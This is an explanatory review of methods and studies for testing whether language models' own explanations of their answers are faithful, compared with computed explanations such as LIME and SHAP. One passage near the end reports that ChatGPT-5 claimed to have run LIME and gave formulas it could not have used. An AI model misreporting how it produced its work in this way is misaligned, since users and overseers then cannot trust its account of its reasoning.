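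2. Ask the model to explain each of its answers.
3. Compute a rival explanation of the same answers, for example with occlusion or LIME.
4. Score both explanations with the same tests.
5. Record what each explanation cost in time, money or runs of the model.

Producing a self-explanation takes much less computation than testing it against computed ones. In the study by Huang and colleagues, ChatGPT gave its word scores in the same reply as its answer. Computing the rival explanations and testing them all took about half an hour per film review, so the researchers used only 100 reviews.

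### Asking for the explanation

The prompts below are simplified versions of the ones Huang and colleagues used for word scores and lists, and the ones Madsen and colleagues used for redactions and counterfactuals.

| Format | Sample prompt | How to test the reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word scores | "Is this review positive or negative? Then score each word from −1 to 1 for how far it pushed your answer towards negative or positive." | Delete the words in order of importance |
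| Top-k list | "Is this review positive or negative? Then list the three words that mattered most to your answer." | Delete the listed words, or keep only those |
| Redaction | "Replace words with REDACTED until nobody could tell whether this review is positive or negative." | Have the model classify what remains |
| Counterfactual | "Change as few words as possible so that you would call this review positive." | Have the model classify the edited review |

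The prompt's wording should match what the tester plans to measure. Huang and colleagues told ChatGPT that −1 implied a negative sentiment and 1 a positive one. A model could reasonably take this as a request to rate each word's usual tone. It would then give "good" a positive score in "not good", even though "good" makes that review more negative in the two-word sentiment model from the earlier sections.

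When Huang and colleagues included sample reviews with made-up scores in the prompt, ChatGPT tended to reuse the numbers. In one sample, "great" had a score of 0.825, and ChatGPT gave the word exactly that score in the next review. They dropped the samples because the scores should reflect the model's reasoning, not the prompt writer's.

Testers also have to decide what the model should do with a review that has words missing. ChatGPT sometimes refused to classify such fragments, so Huang and colleagues instructed it to do its best even if the text made no sense. Madsen and colleagues instead offered "unknown" as a possible answer, and a list of important words passed their test only if the model could no longer classify the review without them.

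This standard differs from asking which words drove the answer. If we redact "not" from "not good", a model may confidently answer "positive", so a list containing only "not" would fail. The test is still fair, because the prompt asked for the words whose removal would make the sentiment impossible to determine. But a model could pass by redacting the entire review. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that such an explanation would be faithful but useless to people, and report that this didn't happen in practice.

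### Why the rival needs the same prompt

If a model gives its answer before its explanation, the explanation can't have influenced the answer and may be a justification made up afterwards. If the explanation comes first, it becomes part of the text from which the model generates the answer, so it can change the answer.

Huang and colleagues tried both orders on 100 reviews. ChatGPT classified 92% of the reviews correctly when it gave no explanation, 88% when it answered first and 85% when it explained first. These gaps are small for a sample of 100. But when ChatGPT answered first, it had not yet written any explanation, so the longer instructions alone must have changed at least four of its answers.

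A language model's output depends on its weights and on all the text it has received so far, so Huang and colleagues treat ChatGPT under two different prompts as two different models. Anyone comparing a self-explanation with occlusion or LIME must therefore compute those scores under the prompt that produced the self-explanation. For example, suppose we want an occlusion score for "good" to compare with scores from an explanation-first prompt. We submit the remaining text, "not", with that full prompt, let the model write its word scores, and use only the answer that follows. If the prompts differed, LIME could do worse in the comparison simply because it explained the model's behaviour under another prompt.

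The rule can't be applied to top-k lists in this design, because asking for a list changes the prompt. Huang and colleagues treated the lists as if an outside explainer had written them for the model that produces word scores, which may have put the lists at a disadvantage.

A simpler design is to get the answer with a plain prompt and ask for the explanation in a follow-up message. The request can't affect an answer the model has already given, so the same plain prompt can be used to compute the rival explanation and to run the tests. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used this design with counterfactuals in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. The design also separates the decision from the explanation, which Herrewijnen and colleagues argue is necessary for a faithful explanation.

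### Scoring explanations that pick out words

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Two of the best known come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven data sets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Let f(x) be the model's probability for its original answer on the text x, and let r be the words that the explanation picks out:

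comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower score means the words are closer to being sufficient.

A decision flip is a cruder test. It scores 1 if deleting the top word, or the top few, changes the model's label, and 0 otherwise. A related measure is the share of words you have to delete, in order of importance, before the label changes.

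The area under the deletion curve tests a full ranking. We delete the words one at a time, starting with the most important, and plot the probability of the original answer against the share of words deleted. If f₀ is the probability on the full text and f_k the probability after k deletions, a text of d words has

area = (1/d) × Σ (f_{k−1} + f_k) / 2

where k runs from 1 to d. A good ranking makes the probability drop early, so a smaller area is better.

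The two-word model gives "not good" a 0.9 probability of being negative. The probability is 0.6 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "good" alone and 0.5 for an empty review. The table lists scores for two explanations, one that names "not" as the important word and one that names "good".

| Test | Better score | Naming "not" | Naming "good" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
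| Sufficiency | lower | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Decision flip | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Area under the deletion curve | lower | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Naming "not" scores better than naming "good" on all four measures. For the area measure, deleting "not" first takes the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and then to 0.5, while deleting "good" first takes it from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.5.

Both explanations must pick out the same number of words, because one that listed every word in the review would get a perfect sufficiency score of zero without showing which words mattered. Huang and colleagues allowed one word for every five in the review and cut longer explanations to that length. ChatGPT's explanation-first scores took fewer than three different values per review on average, although the reviews averaged 18 words, so many words tied. The researchers deleted tied words in random order, so part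 of each test result was due to chance.

### Checking a counterfactual in a fresh session

The basic test of a counterfactual is validity, which the previous section introduced:

validity = counterfactuals that produce the requested answer / all counterfactuals

The tester has to submit the edited input in a new session, so that only the edit can change the model's answer. Madsen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that advises against hiring a candidate. Asked for a small edit that would change its advice, the model replaces the candidate's biology degree with one in computer science. If the tester submits the edited CV in the same conversation, the model's input still includes the request for a CV that would get a "yes", and the model may answer "yes" because of that request rather than the degree.

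A second problem arises when the model's original answer is wrong. Suppose the model labels a positive review as negative, and the prompt, which assumes the correct label, asks for an edit that makes the review negative. The model could return the review unchanged and pass the test. Madsen and colleagues avoided this by testing only inputs that the model had classified correctly, so their results don't show how well models explain their mistakes, which is where users may need explanations most. Mayne and colleagues avoided the problem without discarding any inputs, by always asking for an edit that would reverse the model's own answer.

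Validity alone is too easy to achieve. A model that replaces any negative review with "I loved every minute" will probably pass every time. Mayne and colleagues therefore also measure excess distance, which is how much further a counterfactual goes than it needed to:

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the model's counterfactual, and x* is the closest input on which the model gives the other answer. The distance d is Gower's distance, which divides the change in each field by that field's range and averages the results over all fields.

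The refused applicant from the previous section earns £30,000, has spent two years in the same job, and needs either an income of £45,000 or six years in the job to be approved. If incomes range from £0 to £100,000 and time in the job from 0 to 20 years, the income route has a distance of (0.15 + 0) / 2 = 0.075 and the employment route a distance of (0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.1, so the closest approval is at £45,000. If the model's explanation gives £80,000 as an income it would have approved, the distance is 0.25 and the excess is 0.175. If the explanation gives £40,000, the counterfactual is invalid and its excess distance doesn't count.

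Average excess distance covers only valid counterfactuals, so a model that nearly always changes too little can still get an excellent average from its few successes. Readers therefore need to see the share of counterfactuals that are valid as well. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also doesn't distinguish near misses from large ones.

Finding x* requires knowing the model's answer to every input that might be closer. Mayne and colleagues used records with only two to four fields and ran the model on every combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 records per task, so they could look up its answer to any counterfactual. This is impossible for free text such as film reviews, so researchers who test edits to such text can usually only count the changed words.

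### Measuring what an observer learns

Simulatability gain applies to any format, including free prose. An observer, who may be a person or another language model, predicts the model's outputs on a set of inputs, once with the explanation and once without it:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If the observer predicts 70 of 100 outputs correctly without the explanation and 78 with it, the gain is 0.08. A computed explanation of the same answer can go through the same test with the same observer and inputs.

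The subtraction matters because observers can often guess a model's outputs without help. It also limits the possible gain, since an observer who is already right 95% of the time can improve by at most 0.05. Dividing the gain by the room for improvement partly corrects for this, and in the example above gives 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27. The result still depends on the observer, since a physician and a student may learn different amounts from the same explanation. A low gain could therefore mean that the explanation was unfaithful or just that the observer couldn't use it.

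### Comparing the inputs behind answer and explanation

Prose such as "'not' reverses the praise in 'good'" doesn't give the tester a list of words to delete. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, propose a measure called CC-SHAP that doesn't require anyone to interpret the explanation. It compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with the parts that influenced the explanation:

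1. Compute a Shapley value φ for each input token, separately for every token of the answer.
2. Turn the values into shares by dividing each one by the sum of their absolute sizes: rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|.
3. Average the shares over the answer's tokens. This gives a list of numbers, a, with one for each input token.
4. Do the same for the tokens of the explanation, which gives a second list, e.
5. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists: CC-SHAP = (a · e) / (|a| × |e|).

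A CC-SHAP score of 1 means that the inputs contributed in the same proportions to the answer and the explanation, 0 means that the proportions are unrelated, and −1 means that they are exactly opposite. For the answer "negative" on "not good", the Shapley values are 0.45 for "not" and −0.05 for "good", so the shares are 0.9 and −0.1. CC-SHAP is 0.77 if the shares for the explanation are 0.6 and 0.4, and 0 if they are 0.1 and 0.9.

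CC-SHAP gives more stable results than tests that edit the input or the explanation. When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated their tests three times with seven models, the results of the editing tests varied a lot because the models wrote different explanations each time, while CC-SHAP's results hardly changed. CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example and needs the model's output probabilities.

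CC-SHAP ignores what an explanation means, so a false explanation could score as well as a true one. For example, the false explanation "'good' counted in the review's favour, but 'not' outweighed it" could draw on the two words in the same proportions as a true one. An accurate explanation can also score badly. To write that "good" made little difference, the model has to copy "good" from the review, so the word probably has a much larger share of the influence on the explanation than on the answer.

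### Consistent or faithful?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing tests of models' explanations, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests check only whether the model's outputs, or the inputs behind them, are consistent with each other, not how the model produced them internally. A model trained to imitate both human answers and human explanations might produce them through separate internal processes whose results happen to agree. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

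They also ran a range of tests on 11 models and five tasks, and found that the tests contradict each other. On one task, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2's step-by-step explanations on the same task passed either 0% or 100% of the time, because GPT-2 kept its answer whatever the researchers changed. Keeping the answer counts as a pass if the researchers only reworded the reasoning, but as a failure if they inserted a mistake into it.

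Madsen and colleagues, by contrast, call a counterfactual faithful if it passes the check in a new session. The disagreement is mostly about whether to judge faithfulness by the model's behaviour or by its reasoning process, the two standards from the first section. Running the model on the edited input can determine whether a counterfactual is faithful only under the behavioural standard.

According to Madsen and colleagues, a failed check is harder to interpret than a passed one because the same model might have given a faithful explanation in response to another prompt. A failure therefore doesn't show that the model can't explain itself, but the explanation it gave was still wrong. Madsen and colleagues tested six prompt patterns and consider it a significant problem if even one produces unfaithful explanations, because ordinary users are unlikely to try several wordings.

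### Deletion damages the input

Tests that delete words run the model on odd inputs, a weakness they share with occlusion and LIME. Huang and colleagues tracked ChatGPT's written rating of the review "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" as they deleted one word after another. Removing "ever" left the rating at 0.9, and removing "greatest" lowered it to 0.8. It stayed there until only "One of the, movies" remained. Removing "One" then lowered it to 0.5. That drop was three times as large as the one for "greatest", more likely because the remaining fragment no longer looked like a review than because "One" mattered more.

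*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be for images. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant value cut a network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. But networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, and the original network's accuracy fell mainly because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

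Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains new networks on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. A larger fall indicates a better ranking, with a random ranking as the baseline. They tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information. Without retraining, the worst possible ranking looked good, because deleting useless features quickly reduced accuracy. With retraining, accuracy stayed high until informative features were removed. On photographs, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings.

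Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one that the method explained. If the original network relied on a bird's beak, a new one may learn to use the feet instead, and its accuracy may barely fall. ROAR also measures a method over a whole data set, so it can't test a single explanation. It would take too much computation for a large language model, since Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered data sets and trained five networks on each.

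An importance map's ROAR score can also improve without the map gaining any information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing maps without using the model or the data often improved their scores. They traced this to ROAR's bias toward blurry maps. One likely reason is that a network can reconstruct scattered missing pixels from their neighbours more easily than it can reconstruct a whole patch.

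An easier precaution with language models is to replace words with a visible marker, because plain deletion can leave ungrammatical text. Madsen and colleagues did this and told the model what the marker meant. Mentioning the marker in the prompt hardly affected Llama 2 70B's accuracy. Testers can also delete an equal number of randomly chosen words for comparison. If deleting the words the explanation cites lowers the probability by 0.5 and deleting random ones lowers it by 0.4, the explanation's choice of words accounts for a drop of only about 0.1.

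### Tests that favour one method

A test can favour an explanation method that uses the same operation as the test. Occlusion's top word, for example, is the one most likely to change the label when deleted. As expected, Huang and colleagues found that occlusion beat both LIME and ChatGPT's own scores on single-word decision flips, whether the answer or the explanation came first. It did not come first on comprehensiveness, sufficiency or the share of words needed for a flip, which all involve deleting several words. Occlusion's win is therefore weak evidence about which explanation is more faithful in general.

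Validity, the share of edits that change the model's prediction as intended, favours computed counterfactuals, because a search such as MiCE discards the edits that fail, while a model writing its own counterfactual usually gets one attempt. Testers can still report the comparison if they also report how many times each method ran the model.

Coarse outputs also make explanations hard to compare. The confidence figures that ChatGPT wrote for Huang and colleagues were usually round numbers such as 0.8, and deleting a single word often left the figure unchanged. Occlusion therefore gave an importance score of exactly zero to 82.6% of words in the explanation-first setting and 54.5% in the answer-first setting. Under these conditions, the tests may miss differences in quality between explanations that get similar scores.

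### Answers that vary between runs

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a single run can't settle whether an explanation is faithful, because answers vary. Suppose a model answers "negative" in 70% of runs, both before and after an edit. The edit has no effect, but one run of each version will give different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Comparing the proportions over many runs of each version avoids mistaking this variation for an effect. Setting the model to always choose its most probable next token also removes much of the variation, but it doesn't help with sensitivity to wording.

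Mayne and colleagues tested whether unstable answers could explain why some counterfactuals failed. They had Llama 3.3 70B predict incomes from age and education under 50 versions of the question, with random variation switched on. Its predictions were stable except in a narrow band where the answer changed from one income bracket to the other. Of the counterfactuals that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 versions. Varying answers therefore can't account for most of the failures in this test, which covered one model and a task with only two fields.

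Herrewijnen and colleagues raise another objection that repeated runs can't resolve. When a model writes its own counterfactual, the text may contain patterns that affect the model's answer, for example because the model prefers its own writing. The answer might then change because of who wrote the edit, not what the edit changed. A tester could check for this by also having the model rewrite reviews without changing their sentiment. If these rewrites also change its answers, a high validity score means less.

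### What each test can and cannot show

| Test | What a good score shows | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | The model is less confident without the chosen words | Whether missing information or damaged text lowered its confidence |
| Sufficiency | The chosen words alone support the answer | Whether the model used them in the same way in the full text |
| Decision flip | Deleting the chosen words changes the label | Any effect too small to change the label |
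| Area under the deletion curve | The ranking puts influential words near the top | How the words interact, or whether odd inputs caused the drop |
| ROAR | New models do worse without the chosen features | What the original model relied on |
| Validity | The edit produces the requested answer | Whether a much smaller edit would also work |
| Excess distance | How far a valid counterfactual overshoots the nearest one | How badly the invalid ones missed |
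| Simulatability gain | The explanation helps this observer predict outputs | Whether it describes the process inside the model |
| CC-SHAP | The answer and the explanation draw on the inputs in similar proportions | Whether the explanation is true |

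## Do a model's own explanations do as well as computed ones?

Direct comparisons have had mixed results. In 2023, ChatGPT's importance scores for words in film reviews did about as well as those computed by LIME. In 2026, newer models' explanations of how they matched database records did clearly worse than computed explanations.

### A near tie on 100 film reviews

Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's own word scores with occlusion and LIME on 100 sentences from film reviews. ChatGPT gave its explanation either before or after its answer. The table gives the main results on the tests from the previous section.

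| Order and method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Decision flip (higher is better) | Share of words deleted before a flip (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation first: occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Explanation first: LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Explanation first: ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Answer first: occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
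| Answer first: LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Answer first: ChatGPT | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

LIME came first or tied for first in five of the eight comparisons, ChatGPT in three and occlusion in two. The margins are small for a sample of this size. The difference between decision-flip rates of 0.16 and 0.13, for example, is three reviews.

Huang and colleagues doubted that their tests could distinguish a good explanation from a bad one, and a fifth test strongly supports that doubt. It correlates a method's ranking of the words with the change in ChatGPT's confidence when the researchers delete each word alone. Occlusion ranks words by exactly that change, so it should have scored close to 1. Instead, it scored 0.00 in one setting and −0.02 in the other, and LIME and ChatGPT's own explanations scored just as close to zero. ChatGPT's round confidence figures had left most words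 tied, and the researchers had to order tied words randomly.

Deleting the top word changed the answer in only 7% to 18% of reviews. The figure was about 25% in earlier tests of RoBERTa, an older language model whose probabilities change more gradually.

ChatGPT's word scores were nearly as coarse as its confidence scores, taking about three different values per review when it explained first and about six when it answered first. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained to imitate people gives the sort of number a person would. They also suggest that readers may find such scores easier to understand, but they did not test this.

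The researchers also asked ChatGPT for short lists of important words. LIME's words did better than ChatGPT's when the researchers deleted the chosen words, with comprehensiveness of 0.17 and 0.18 against 0.10 and 0.11. ChatGPT's did very slightly better when the researchers kept only the chosen words. So LIME may have been better at finding words that the answer depended on, though again the sample was small.

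Explanations with similar test results often picked out different words. Every pair of methods disagreed strongly by the measures Krishna and colleagues introduced. Huang and colleagues suggest that the tests may be too weak to separate the methods, or that all the methods may be mediocre and a much better explanation may exist. A third possibility is that a review has several equally good explanations. In "dull, awful", where either word is enough for the answer, one explanation could name "dull" and another "awful", and they would score the same despite disagreeing completely.

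Asking for an explanation also made ChatGPT less accurate. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 88% or 85% when it also had to score the words. When it had to list words instead, its accuracy fell to 83% if it answered first and 80% if it explained first.

### Words that people would also choose

In a study of four open models, self-explanations were much closer to human annotators' choices of evidence than computed explanations were. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, tested versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Mixtral. The models judged the sentiment of film reviews in English, Danish and Italian, and decided whether a news article contained evidence of a particular warning sign of forced labour, such as physical and sexual violence. The annotators had already marked the words they considered evidence for each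 label.

The computed explanations came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the output back through the network. In early trials the models marked about 80% of the words in a review, while human annotators had marked about 30%, so Brandl and Eberle limited how many words the models could mark in reviews. They took as many top-scoring words from relevance propagation as the annotators had marked.

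They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each mark 30% of the words at random, they will agree on 58% of the words (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), mostly by leaving the same ones unmarked. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

On English reviews, self-explanations from three of the models had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.60 with the annotators, and Mixtral's had 0.32 to 0.35. Agreement was lower on the news articles, where self-explanations had a kappa of 0.06 to 0.16 for "abuse of vulnerability" and 0.24 to 0.44 for physical and sexual violence, which has a more distinctive vocabulary. Relevance propagation agreed with the annotators only slightly on some of the data and not at all on the rest.

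These figures measure only plausibility, because the annotators explained their own reading of the text, not the models' answers. Suppose a model labels a review negative because of a stray comma but gives "boring" as the reason. The annotators would probably have marked "boring" too, so the false explanation would get a high kappa, while an algorithm that correctly picked out the comma would score no better than chance.

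Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness by masking the chosen words and measuring the model's probability for its original answer. Self-explanations, relevance propagation and the annotators' words did about equally well overall. Whether self-explanations or relevance propagation did better depended on the model and the task.

The annotators had no access to the models, yet masking the words they marked affected the models' answers as much as masking the words the models named. A model could therefore match relevance propagation on this test by marking the words a sensible reader would mark, without any information about how it reached its answer.

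When Brandl and Eberle investigated why masking had so little effect on the answer, they found that relevance propagation usually gave its highest scores to the task instructions, such as the question or the definition of a forced-labour indicator. Annotators who mark words in a review can't mark the instructions, so their low agreement with relevance propagation doesn't show that it was wrong. The instructions may have influenced the answer even though neither the annotators nor the models could select them.

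Two limits make the results less general. Brandl and Eberle asked for explanations only when the model had answered correctly. The film reviews were also probably in the models' training data, and Brandl and Eberle couldn't rule out that the human annotations were too. If so, a model's apparent agreement with the annotations might come partly from having memorized them.

### What a model thinks matters for a loan

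The evidence from loan applications is thinner. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three open models with seven to nine billion parameters estimate the probability that each borrower would repay, using 21 fields from the records of LendingClub, an American lending platform. They computed SHAP scores for 250 loans and separately asked each model whether each field would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all.

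AlMarri and colleagues compare the replies with SHAP in detail for two fields, the borrower's debt-to-income ratio and the loan's risk grade. Across three models, the replies matched SHAP in five of the six comparisons. The exception was Gemma 2 9B, which answered that a high debt-to-income ratio counted against repayment, although its SHAP scores suggested that high ratios raised its estimates. One mismatch in six is little support for the abstract's claim that self-explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP.

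Their prompt is also a weak test of self-explanation. They give the model a field's name and ask how that field will affect "the application", without showing it a loan or any of its own estimates. A model could answer from general knowledge about lending, and would then give the same answer for every borrower. A mismatch with SHAP would show that the model doesn't follow its own general beliefs, which is useful to know but isn't quite the same as showing that it explained a particular answer falsely.

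The sign of a SHAP score is not always reliable either. AlMarri and colleagues also trained LightGBM, a conventional model built from decision trees, on the same loans. In its SHAP scores, a higher interest rate appeared to raise the predicted chance of repayment. This is probably because the risk grade already accounts for most of the danger that a high interest rate signals, which makes the interest rate's own score hard to interpret. Gemma's odd result for debt might have a similar cause. Changing only the debt-to-income ratio on a few dozen applications and running Gemma again would have shown how debt actually affects its predictions.

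### A clear gap on database records

A much larger study found that computed explanations were better. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, had models decide whether two database records described the same thing. For example, a model might have to decide whether a "Nikon D850" with a full-frame sensor, listed by one shop, is the same camera as a "Nikon D750" listed by another.

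The researchers used Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten data sets. Seven were public collections of products, beers and restaurants. The researchers generated the other three so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. In a single reply, each model gave its answer, an importance score for every feature, and an edited pair of records that should reverse the answer. A feature was either a whole field, such as the price, or a single word. The researchers didn't tell the models how to work out the scores or the edits, because they wanted to study the explanations that models give unaided.

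The prompts came in three styles. The plain prompt described the task and the two kinds of explanation. The reasoning prompt also asked the model to work step by step. The example prompt added ten solved pairs, five matching and five non-matching, each with explanations.

The rivals were three algorithms designed for record matching:

- Lemon masks or replaces features many times and fits a linear formula to the model's answers, as LIME does.
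- Minun looks for the shortest series of word changes that turns one record into the other and reverses the answer on the way.
- Certa borrows values from other records. If the model answers that records A and B don't match, Certa finds a record C that the model does match with B, and copies C's values into A until the answer changes. It repeats this with many records. A field's importance is the share of reversals in which Certa had changed that field, and the counterfactual changes the set of fields that most reliably reversed the answer.

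To test importance scores, the researchers deleted between 10% and 90% of the features, most important first, and measured how well the model still matched records. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve, and a lower score is better. For counterfactuals, they measured validity by running the model on the edited pair. The table gives averages over the ten data sets for explanations that used whole fields. The ranges cover the three prompts.

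| Model | Deletion score: own | Lemon | Certa | Validity: own | Minun | Certa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.18–0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The computed methods did better than the models' own explanations in every comparison within a model, and the differences were statistically significant. There was also a gap for single words, where the models' own scores averaged 0.13 to 0.29 and the computed ones were below 0.1.

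Problems in the published figures make the exact size of the gap between the models' own explanations and computed ones uncertain, but they don't remove it. In their text, Teofili and colleagues give the validity of the models' own counterfactuals as 0.63 to 0.81, compared with 0.82 to 1 for the computed and hybrid methods, but their chart has averages of 0.71 to 0.83 for the models' own. The chart also has identical validity figures for ChatGPT-5 and Llama on all ten data sets under all three prompts, which is almost certainly a copying error. The worst average deletion score, Llama's 0.32 with the reasoning prompt, depends heavily on a score of 0.90 on one restaurant data set, where Llama scored 0.10 and 0.04 with the other prompts.

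Certa's perfect validity is unsurprising, since the method looks for changes that reverse the answer. Minun is a more informative comparison because its search sometimes failed. With its best prompt, Claude's validity was only eight percentage points below Minun's. Teofili and colleagues did not measure how large the edits were, so the computed counterfactuals may have changed more of the record than necessary.

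Lemon's result is probably the most convincing in the table. Lemon fits a general formula and doesn't search for reversals, yet its deletion scores were about half those of the best self-explanations from the same model.

All the importance methods did worse on the most extreme data set, which has 105 fields per record. The models' own deletion scores there ranged from 0.39 to 0.78, Lemon's from 0.19 to 0.35 and Certa's from 0.12 to 0.18. The computed methods' scores are therefore below 0.1 on average, but not on every data set.

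### The same decision under three prompts

The models' explanations changed considerably with the wording of the prompt. Teofili and colleagues compared the feature rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.4 means 70% of the pairs are in the same order and 30% reversed. Average tau between prompts was 0.61 to 0.66 for ChatGPT-5, 0.29 to 0.66 for Llama and 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude. The models' counterfactuals also varied with the wording of the prompt.

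Random variation can't explain much of this, because the researchers used the most predictable setting for generating text, and results changed little over five repetitions. But unstable explanations aren't necessarily unfaithful. Huang and colleagues argued that a model given two different prompts is in effect two models. A reasoning prompt may lead Claude to rely on different fields, and a faithful explanation would then have to change. The researchers could have checked this by computing Certa's scores separately under each prompt and measuring whether they changed as much as Claude's own explanations did.

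Better prompting helped but did not close the gap. With the example prompt, ChatGPT-5's deletion score for whole fields fell from 0.23 to 0.15 and Llama's from 0.29 to 0.21. For Claude, only two of twelve comparisons between prompts were statistically significant. The models may have learned from the examples which fields usually matter for a kind of product, which would improve their scores without giving them any information about the specific decision they were explaining.

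Claude also seemed to explain its mistakes much less faithfully than its correct answers. Its deletion score was 0.47 to 0.48 worse on incorrect answers with the plain and reasoning prompts, and 0.09 worse when the prompt included examples. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama, the gap was at most 0.05. This would be an important weakness because people often need explanations most when a model is wrong.

But the measure may not suit that question. The deletion test uses the F1 score, which measures how well the model finds the true matches. If the researchers calculated F1 on the incorrect answers alone, it started at zero, and deleting features could only raise it. A bad deletion score might then mean that the deletions had changed Claude's answers, as they should if the explanation was faithful.

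### Do the scores and the counterfactuals agree?

A model that calls a field decisive might be expected to edit that field when asked to reverse its answer. Teofili and colleagues tested this with the share of the total importance score that falls on the edited features:

alignment = importance of the edited features / importance of all features

Their Nikon example has importance scores of 0.6 and 0.7 for the two model names, and 0.2 and 0.01 for the two sensors. If the counterfactual changes "D850" to "D750" in the first record, its alignment is 0.6 / 1.51, or about 0.40. This is the expected edit, but the other record's model name still has almost half of the total importance. An alignment well below 1 therefore does not show that the two explanations contradict each other.

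In the chart, average agreement for whole fields was 0.72 to 0.78 for ChatGPT-5, 0.28 to 0.43 for Claude and 0.06 to 0.34 for Llama. But Teofili and colleagues write in the text that Claude's explanations agree best and that ChatGPT-5's agree little. The text and chart conflict in both the preprint and the published version, so ranking the models on this point would require the underlying data.

The chart also gives mixed support for their conclusion that computed explanations are more coherent. Certa's alignment was 0.45 to 0.50, lower than ChatGPT-5's. But Certa did better on the share of edited fields that were also among the most important ones, scoring 0.76 against ChatGPT-5's 0.32 to 0.37.

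Neither measure tests faithfulness. A model that writes its importance scores and its counterfactual in one reply can make them consistent even if neither describes its behaviour. Accurate explanations may also disagree, because a feature can have a high importance score without being necessary or sufficient for the answer, as explained in the section on contrastive explanations.

The model's scores for fields and words were even less consistent with each other. The researchers averaged the word scores in each field and compared the resulting ranking of fields with the model's direct ranking. The correlations were mostly close to zero. Certa's correlations were positive but modest, so some of the inconsistency probably comes from the method of comparison. Averaging can hide one decisive word, such as a model number, among many that don't matter.

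### The procedures that models described

In a preprint of the same paper, Teofili and colleagues also asked each model for the precise procedure it had used to produce its scores and its counterfactual, after it had answered and explained itself. They collected 20 replies from each model. The published version omits this experiment.

Claude described a rule of thumb in which a field gets a positive score if the two records differ on it and a negative score if they agree, with larger scores for fields that usually identify a product. It compared this to LIME but said it had not run LIME. It gave the same description in all 20 replies.

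ChatGPT-5 usually wrote that it had run LIME, and supplied the formulas. It can't have done so within a single reply, because LIME needs the model's answers to many altered inputs. In several replies it wrote that its numbers were "illustrative placeholders" or came from a simple rule. Llama's replies were the least consistent, describing seven different procedures, from counting shared words to setting every score to zero.

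Teofili and colleagues conclude that the models' inability to carry out a proper procedure is a root cause of their unreliable explanations. Twenty replies per model are too few to support that conclusion. A person can correctly name the word that decided their opinion without running an algorithm, and a model might too. ChatGPT-5 also gave a false account of its method, yet its deletion scores were similar to Claude's. The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that a model's description of how it made an explanation can be made up even when the mathematics in it is correct.

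### Using self-explanations to save computation

Self-explanations take very little extra computation, while computed ones can require hundreds of runs of the model. The table gives the figures from these studies, with occlusion on an 18-word review for comparison.

| Explanation | Runs of the model |
| --- | --- |
| Self-explanation in the same reply as the answer | no extra runs |
| Occlusion on an 18-word review | 19 |
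| LIME on a film review (Huang and colleagues) | 183 on average |
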